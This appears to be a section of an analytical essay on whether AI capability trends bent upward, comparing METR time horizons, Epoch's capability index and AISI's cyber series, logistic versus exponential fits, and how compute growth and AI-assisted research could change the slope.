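If the join between METR's two collections caused the bend, the bend should appear when models cross the join. In METR's scores on its original suite, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-3.5 solved 21% and GPT-4 solved 36%. TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon, but at six percentage points per doubling, that reduces its score by only about four points. The frontier therefore passed 25% by March 2023, about a year before most fits place the break. That date is still within the widest interval for METR's data, so the join may have contributed, but its timing is a poor match for a change in spring 2024.

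A different measurement problem better matches when the slope changed. In the flat stretch that Fithian found, between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons can grow quickly with little improvement in ability. On METR's original suite, the best horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither was a reasoning model. The flat stretch could explain why METR's chart steepened before reasoning models existed.

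The effect should have ended once horizons passed half an hour, but growth did not slow down then. On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, compared with every 196 days in METR's trend since 2019. The join between collections could explain why the slope stayed steep, but it fits the date of the change badly. The flat stretch fits the date well but doesn't explain why the slope stayed steep.

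Few tasks support the slope since 2024. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range that the original suite covered with 14 tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, METR's times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's, and its chart would understate recent growth.

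Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison than any trend line. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind V3. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scores 6.6 points higher in Epoch AI's data. The spread of new benchmarks over several years can't easily explain a gap that large between two versions of one base model.

The choice of tests may still affect how big the gap looks. METR's original suite gave V3 a horizon of 18 minutes and R1 a horizon of 27 minutes, a difference of about half a doubling. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the horizon doubled with about every 7 ECI points, so the 6.6-point gap between V3 and R1 should have meant almost a full doubling. The horizons are too noisy for one pair to prove much, but the direction of the mismatch fits the essay's prediction that the ECI gives more weight to reasoning than METR's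 tasks do.

Measurement problems probably exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, especially on METR's chart. But the steep slope since then is much harder to explain entirely by known faults in the tests, at least for code and mathematics.

### Trends on other sets of tasks

When a series uses the same set of tasks throughout, a change in its slope can't come from adding new tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described such a series for cybersecurity in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task to keep results comparable.

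In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, at the same success rate and over a similar period. The two organisations used different tasks and human timings, but the rates are nearly the same, which makes it less likely that the steep slope comes from how METR put its suite together.

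The series starts when reasoning models appeared, so it has no slow period to compare with the fast one. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months, but it rested on fewer models, and the change by February may reflect better data more than faster progress. A fixed suite also doesn't entirely rule out the essay's mechanism, because the suite's long tasks could separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than its short tasks do.

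Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came out well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit therefore lets AISI keep estimating horizons, but the estimates understate what the newest models can do.

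METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks. Many of them publish only a total score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the total score.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
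|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | doubles about every 20 months |

Unlike METR's task suite, the mathematics and science benchmarks don't combine 30-second actions with long software tasks, yet their horizons doubled about as fast as METR's or faster. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains. This supports a fast rate in the mid-2020s, but most of the series are too short to show whether the rate was slower before.

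METR also acknowledges a selection problem. People tend to publish a benchmark when models are about to improve on it, so a sample of popular benchmarks will favor fast-moving fields. Some of the growth rates also depend on the method. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the true success curve is much steeper than the one METR assumed for total scores, so the estimate from total scores showed faster growth than the full calculation. This is the kind of distortion the essay describes, in which a wrong assumption about discrimination produces a wrong growth rate.

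Self-driving is the only domain in the comparison measured in actual use. METR took the average distance Tesla's cars travelled before a driver had to intervene and converted it to driving time. That time has grown slowly, which loosely fits Epoch's caution about generalising from code and mathematics. But drivers may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, and METR believes that Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead.

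### Whether a second break followed

The public ECI shows no clear break after 2024. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models runs straight from September 2024 to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, close to the predicted 162.0. No model had beaten that score by the end of August, but a gap of nearly three months is not unusual. The record o1 set in December 2024 stood for over three months.

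The claim of a second break rests on non-public data from Anthropic, including data on unreleased models, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which is that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, for the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

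The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period began in March 2024, so METR is describing an acceleration on top of the already faster slope. He accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

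Epoch's public scores suggest another reason to be careful about applying the result to the whole industry. The table compares growth before and after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. It starts with Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and ends with Fable 5, both of which led the field when they came out.

| | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
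|---|---|---|---|
| Best Anthropic model | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.7 |
| Best model from any company | 14.8 points a year | 18.0 points a year | 1.2 |

Progress in Anthropic's public models sped up by a factor close to the earlier estimate of 1.7, but progress at the frontier as a whole sped up far less. Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and led by June, so part of its faster growth came from catching up. These rates depend on single models whose scores are uncertain by about three points, and a ratio of 1.2 could easily be noise. The rates also exclude the three internal models behind METR's higher figure, which Anthropic finished training later.

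Internal models are also hard to place on the horizontal axis because they have no release date. An analyst has to date them by something else, such as the end of training. If the chart plots older models by release date, the newest points are too far left by comparison, which makes the line too steep.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Data from OpenAI don't settle the question either. Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, but this compares OpenAI's progress with forecasts, not with its own earlier pace.

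Extending Epoch's line to the end of December 2026 gives a rough test for the public frontier. The line predicts a score of about 170 for the next record model, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. If the frontier had grown at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, it would have reached about 186. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to a new statistical model for the ECI on 4 November, and Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on the TH2 suite on 20 November. Until someone recalculates the older models' results with the new methods, a bend in either chart at the end of 2026 could come from the change of method.

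## How successive methods can sustain a trend after each one slows

If reasoning models steepened the trend in 2024, the long line on METR's chart may show the combined progress of several methods rather than one steady process. Each method would improve quickly, run out of easy gains and be replaced by another. Whether the trend continued would then depend mainly on whether the next method arrived in time.

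### How S-curves add up to an exponential

The usual model for a single method is the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling, and levels off. Suppose each new method eventually makes the time horizon 16 times as long, or four doublings, and its effect builds up along a logistic curve:

multiplier = 1 + 15 × σ((t − m)/w)

Here m is the date of the method's midpoint, and w determines how gradually the method matures. If a new method reaches its midpoint every 28 months, the horizon doubles four times in that period, or once every seven months, which is the pace METR reported in 2025. The horizon keeps growing at this pace even though each method stops contributing after a few years. If methods reached their midpoints every 16 months, the horizon would double every four months.

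When w is six months, the horizon gains 1.85 doublings in one half of each 28-month cycle and 2.15 in the other. METR's estimates are far too noisy to show the difference. When w is three months, the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 doublings, and the chart starts to look like a staircase.

A logarithmic chart gives little warning that a method is running out. At its midpoint, the method has already made the horizon 8.5 times as long, which is 3.1 of its four doublings. Unless a successor is under way by then, the trend has less than one doubling left.

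Aircraft speed records followed this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, describes three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its physical limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to build a successor, so the record has stood since 1976. The essay argues that a good engineer could have calculated the last engine's limit in advance. Nobody can yet calculate the limit of an AI training method.

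### The methods behind the AI trend

The oldest candidate is pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict text and gets better results by using a larger network and more data. Pretraining accounts for most of the rise from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds to GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes, which happened before reasoning models existed. It is less clear whether pretraining has levelled off. Epoch AI's scores for non-reasoning models barely moved in the year after GPT-4, but then rose by about 11 points a year.

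The evidence for reinforcement learning is more direct. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl credited it with much of that year's progress on problems whose answers are easy to check. Since January, the best score had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. They said these gains had come largely without larger training runs, so bigger pretraining can't explain most of them.

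Developers also began to use more computation at run time, letting a model write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Toby Ord has argued that this was the main cause of recent gains. Epoch AI does not try to separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning, because developers adopted both within the same few months.

The last candidate is agent tools, meaning software that lets a model run code, check its work and keep track of a long task. Marcus thinks much of the progress in early 2026 came from such tools and not from larger models. They can matter, since changing only this software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But METR tests models in its own agent software, so improvements to a company's coding product affect METR's chart only if the model itself gets better at using tools. Kwa and colleagues listed better tool use among the reasons for longer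 horizons, along with greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes and better logical reasoning.

These methods build on one another. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and extra run-time computation helps most when a model has learned to use it. The methods' effects may therefore multiply, as in the example above, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to the trend.

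### A logistic fit to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling curve about as well as an exponential. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used the 15 frontier models in METR's original dataset, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They began with one logistic curve:

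h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had also tried a logistic curve and reported an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. They do not claim to have shown that progress is levelling off, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

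The two teams probably got different dates because they measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. The measured horizon is 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. If a curve predicts half of each, the two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes they are 2.7 and 69, so after squaring, the error on GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much.

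The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve. A logistic curve with the same inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and a growth rate of 0.8% a day has an error close to the one Ge and colleagues report. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of under 20 seconds and GPT-2 a horizon of about a ten-thousandth of a second. Early on, it doubles every 87 days, more than twice as fast as horizons actually grew. These early misses add little to the squared error in minutes. The miss on GPT-4 adds about a seventh as much as a 10% miss on GPT-5 would.

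A least-squares fit to horizons in minutes counts a five-minute error equally for every model. METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon, so in minutes it is largest for the newest models. Giving those models more weight can be reasonable, since a forecast starts from them, but when a fit depends mostly on a few such uncertain points, noise can easily produce an apparent bend.

### The ceiling the curve implies

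A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the height of the data on 6 June 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original estimates from around that date: 92 minutes for o3, released in April, 110 for Grok 4 in July and 137 for GPT-5 in August. A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

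Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset. METR's estimate for it on the same task suite was 289 minutes, 40% above the ceiling. That figure was public in January 2026, before the preprint's date of 9 February. One model doesn't settle the question, because its 95% interval starts at 109 minutes, which is below the ceiling.

The single logistic curve's ceiling has to be adjusted before comparing it with later models, because METR measured them on the TH1.1 suite. GPT-5's horizon rose 55% on that suite, the largest increase for any frontier model in METR's comparison. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.3 hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the bottom of its interval as 5.3 hours, equal to the adjusted ceiling. The interval for Claude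 Mythos Preview starts well above the ceiling, at 8.5 hours. The logistic curve had failed within about six months of its last data point.

An Astral Codex Ten essay ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for curves that people expected to level off sooner than they did. The essay agrees that every exponential must end, but argues that this doesn't tell us when. It recommends assuming that a trend is about halfway through its life if nobody understands its causes. AI has been scaling up since about 2019, so the median guess would be another seven years. Under the simplest version of this rule, a trend of age A has an s/(s + A) chance of ending within s more years, which gives AI scaling a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending in the next two years.

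The rule's result depends heavily on which trend it is applied to. Reasoning models had been around for only about 20 months when the essay appeared, so the same formula gives a 55% chance that their trend ends within two years. The long trend could still continue if something replaced them, so it matters whether progress comes from one process or several.

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper for 2026 under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past, and it now includes a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them.

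### Multiplying base ability by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also built a model that treats reasoning as a separate technology:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In the model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for AI systems without reasoning training. The researchers fitted the model to the record of which tasks each system solved, not to METR's time-horizon estimates. The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. For reasoning it is 6 June 2026, more than six months after the release of the last system in the data.

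On this account, pretraining produced the early exponential growth until it became too expensive to scale, and gains from reasoning then came soon enough to hide the slowdown. Exponential growth would end without another breakthrough of similar size.

The paper supports this with a theorem about a simpler case, in which capability is the product of a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all the curves rise exponentially and their growth rates add up. Each curve soon stops adding to growth after it passes its midpoint, so growth slows step by step. After the last midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its final value. With four curves that each grow 2.7-fold per unit of time, the product grows about 55-fold per unit at first, then 20-fold, 7-fold and 2.7-fold before it levels off.

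On a logarithmic chart, that product bends downwards at every midpoint and never upwards. METR's chart bent upwards in 2024, which the theorem can't reproduce because it assumes that every method grows exponentially from the beginning, even before it is invented. The "1 +" in the fitted model solves this by keeping reasoning from affecting the horizon until reasoning models exist. If every method has such a term, as in the example of 16-fold gains, the line can stay nearly straight for as long as new methods arrive.

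Both versions contain a fixed number of methods, so they stop after the last one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether another breakthrough is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

To compare the curves, they calculated the mean squared error of each in minutes. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | What the researchers fitted it to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
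|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, spline | results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic has by far the lowest error, but it is the only curve that the researchers fitted by minimising this error. The exponential version of the two-part model, in the bottom row, becomes METR's exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so with the same fitting rule it could hardly do worse than METR's. Yet its error is eight times as large. The differences in the table therefore reflect the fitting rules more than the shape of progress.

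Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also say that all the errors were measured on the data used for fitting, and that their own models have more parameters than METR's.

Later measurements fit the two-part model better than the single curve. The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. A line that starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches about seven hours by that date. By then the model's base curve is nearly flat and its reasoning curve is at its midpoint, so the horizon can only about double again, to roughly 14 hours. Adjusted for TH1.1, that limit would be about 22 hours.

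METR could not measure such a horizon reliably on TH1.1. Its estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos came earlier than the two-part model would suggest, but does not contradict that model's ceiling. The November update is a better test. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on a suite with much longer tasks, five months after the supposed inflection. That counts against the inflection date, though a curve that levels off gradually would still look similar to an exponential so soon after its midpoint.

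### Whether reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost

Another argument for a slowdown concerns how developers divide their computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post that put growth at tenfold a year, argues that reinforcement learning steepened the slope because it began as a tiny share of training and developers could raise that share quickly. Once the share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

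Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over those two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth falls back to roughly fourfold a year. If each doubling of this compute adds about the same amount of capability, the capability trend becomes less steep even though the method works as well as before.

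The author expected the rapid scaling to last little more than another year, and the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gains already made would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes horizons about ten times as long. If Ord is right that run-time computation drove the gains, the faster pace would also be temporary, because companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on each answer.

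Bengio and colleagues observed that the gains of 2025 needed no larger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers still had clever techniques to find, which made continued improvement more likely than a plateau. On the temporary-boost account, the companies were using up gains that were available only once. Both readings fit the results of 2025, but they differ over whether there was another technique to find that didn't require larger training runs.

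Even during the scale-up, the gains from reinforcement learning were steady, with no very large jump. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but the best measured horizon was a little over two. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

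By November 2026, the main public measures had not shown the predicted return to the old pace. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, and METR's figure for Mythos was already at least 16 hours in May. The ECI's line for reasoning models stayed straight until June. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly".

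Data from inside Anthropic also support this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the company's recent speed-up. It also saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said it lacked confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the study. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like more of an acceleration than it was.

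Some evidence fits the predicted slowdown. A commenter on the *METR Time Horizons* post thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. Another observed that Opus 4.6 looked like a leap on the 50% horizon but lay almost on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% horizon. The 80% values depend heavily on the curve METR fits, so this pattern is weak evidence. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's internal work, but that series has no data from 2024 or 2025, so it can't show whether the pace fell.

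The forecast of a slowdown beginning in 2026 therefore looks wrong for coding, mathematics and similar work, though one could still begin in 2027. The mechanism behind the forecast could still be correct. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning still had room to grow or whether something else sustained progress as it slowed. One possibility is the use of AI in AI research, which METR estimates, with wide uncertainty, caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

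### A formula for several regimes

A chart with several regimes needs a formula that can change slope more than once. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one for scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to build it. A simple scaling law is a power law, and it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The new formula joins several such lines with smooth bends. With one break it is:

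y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, and x is the amount of data, computing power or another resource. The constant a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d. When x is far below d, the last bracket is almost 1 and the line has a slope of −c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁) and the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). Smaller values of f make the bend sharper.

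Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants. The bent line that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI has a closely related form, but its corners are perfectly sharp and it uses the release date in place of the logarithm of x.

With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to smaller values of x and tested its predictions at larger ones. Its predictions were more accurate than those of four simpler formulas on 69% of the image-classification tasks they tried and 75% of the language tasks. The next most successful formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%, respectively. Most of these tests used a single break, and the data for fitting usually included points around that break.

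An experiment with arithmetic shows that data that stop too early can be insufficient to predict the rest of a curve. The researchers trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed data extending to at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as though averaging infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to about 415.

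The formula explains why. Suppose a break has a sharpness f of 0.1 and a change in slope c₁ of 2. At half the break's position, x/d is 0.5, and raising that to the tenth power gives about 0.001. The bracket then changes y by only about 0.02%. Far enough below the break, curves with different future breaks are indistinguishable, so fitting them to the data can't determine which one is right. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

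*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best curve. A Bayesian method can instead produce a range of curves, which better shows the uncertainty. But when the data show no sign of the next break, the width of that range depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand about how often breaks occur and how large they are.

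A capability chart has far less data than the arithmetic experiment. With two breaks, the formula has nine constants, and Ge and colleagues had 15 frontier models. They put the inflection in reasoning at June 2026, after their data end. A logistic curve bends gradually, so earlier data could in principle show the slowdown. When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has already fallen by a tenth. But the dataset contains at most seven reasoning models, with horizons uncertain by about a factor of two, so the date comes mostly from the assumption that reasoning follows a logistic curve.

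## How compute growth and AI-assisted research could change the slope

New training methods can keep a trend going, and so can applying more computing power and research effort to existing methods. A line fitted to release dates doesn't include these factors. Its slope is the growth rate of computing power and research effort multiplied by the return on them, so the trend bends when either the growth rate or the return changes.

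### Growth multiplied by return

Forecasters often combine the inputs into one quantity, effective compute. It is the computing power a developer uses multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a newer method needs for the same result. Suppose an index such as the ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

C = a + k × ln(P × A)

If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), slower growth in physical compute would flatten the slope. When physical compute grows fivefold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in physical compute slowed to twofold and efficiency growth stayed the same, effective compute would grow sixfold. Capability would then rise 66% as fast, because ln 6 is 66% of ln 15, and an ECI slope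 of 15 points a year would fall to about 10.

This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old pace. That may be too optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the slope falls to 43% of its old value.

The table shows these cases and two more in which efficiency research runs twice as fast, so two years of gains arrive in one year. The last column assumes that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises linearly with C.

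| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Slope compared with the first row | Time-horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 1 | 4 months |
| 2× | 3× | 0.66 | 6 months |
| 2× | 1.6× (slows with compute) | 0.43 | 9.3 months |
| 5× | 9× (research twice as fast) | 1.41 | 2.8 months |
| 2× | 9× (research twice as fast) | 1.07 | 3.7 months |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, breaks growth in effective compute into three parts. Each year, better hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and efficiency grows by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Spending supplies 38% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so if spending stayed level, the slope would fall to 62% of its present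 value.

Efficiency is harder to estimate than the other two. The same report cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold growth a year, which would lower the slope only to 71%. A forecaster who attributes more past progress to better methods will therefore expect a chip shortage to slow progress less, even with the same chart.

### A compute trend that changed its slope

Early trend lines for compute growth were far too steep. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, an image classifier, to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which used about 300,000 times as much compute.

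*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covers 123 systems and reports that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. It also identifies a separate group of very large models, beginning around late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every 10 months. These models started far above the rest, so a single line fitted to all the systems is steeper partly because of that jump in level. The same problem arises when one line is fitted to the ECI scores of both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

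Genewein and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's data, put growth in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade, which is again a doubling every six months. Over six years, that rate gives growth of about 4,100-fold, while OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives about 2.4 million-fold. Anyone who extended OpenAI's line for that long would have overestimated compute by a factor of nearly 600.

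The ECI's slope nearly doubled in 2024. If the largest training runs kept up their steady fourfold growth, the extra slope must have come from faster gains in efficiency or a higher return on compute.

### If compute growth slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's chart. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, as in the third row of the table. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, in which growth slows, the model predicts that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than a straight extrapolation does.

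Much of that delay comes from the model's assumption that efficiency can't improve faster without more compute. That assumption rules out a loop in which AI systems speed up research on a fixed stock of chips, so the forecast is best read as the slow case.

Power, chips and money determine how soon compute growth must slow. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of electrical power, the tightest limit it studied, would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that limit in late 2029, leaving little room for the trend to continue after that.

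Frontier AI companies have not run short of money so far. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Companies growing that fast can keep increasing their spending 2.5-fold a year for some time, but not indefinitely, since ten years of such increases would multiply spending by about 9,500.

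Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade without major obstacles, but they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. METR tentatively found no major obstacles at Anthropic over the next 12 months, which makes the near-term outlook clearer, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

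### AI systems that speed up AI research

A shortage of compute would flatten the line. AI-assisted research could steepen it, because a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and that one helps even more. This loop can begin before AI systems can do research alone, since models can already write code for experiments or produce training data for their successors. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before research was fully automated.

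If compute growth stays the same, though, doubling the speed of efficiency research raises the slope by only 41%, as the table shows. To double the slope, research would have to run about 3.5 times as fast, with efficiency growing 45-fold a year instead of threefold. At the growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, it would have to run about 3.2 times as fast, or 2.7 times if efficiency was already growing sixfold a year.

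Individual researchers would probably need an even larger boost, because a team whose code is ready in an hour may still wait days for a training run. A large gain in personal productivity can therefore go with only a modest change in the slope of a capability chart.

### How shrinking doublings add up

If feedback is strong enough, the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter, which is superexponential growth. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings take:

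4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 26 months instead of the 40 they would take at a constant pace. The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the curve becomes vertical at that date.

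| Change in length of each successive doubling | Ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 50 months | never |
| No change | 40 months | never |
| 2% shorter | 37 months | 200 months |
| 5% shorter | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 26 months | 40 months |
| 15% shorter | 21 months | 27 months |

The date in the last column depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage, and recent data barely narrow down what that percentage is. At 10%, the first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12. That is a difference of about five weeks, while the estimate of a single model's horizon can be uncertain by a whole doubling.

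If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, that implies a specific strength of feedback, meaning how much faster horizons grow as they get longer. Growth in which doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage is called hyperbolic, and its rate rises with a power of the level already reached. At 10%, the power is about 0.15, so horizons would double nearly three times as fast once they were 1,000 times as long. Nobody has measured this power, and it might not stay constant. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow real growth well before the curve becomes vertical and bend it into an S, but they say nobody knows when that would happen for AI research.

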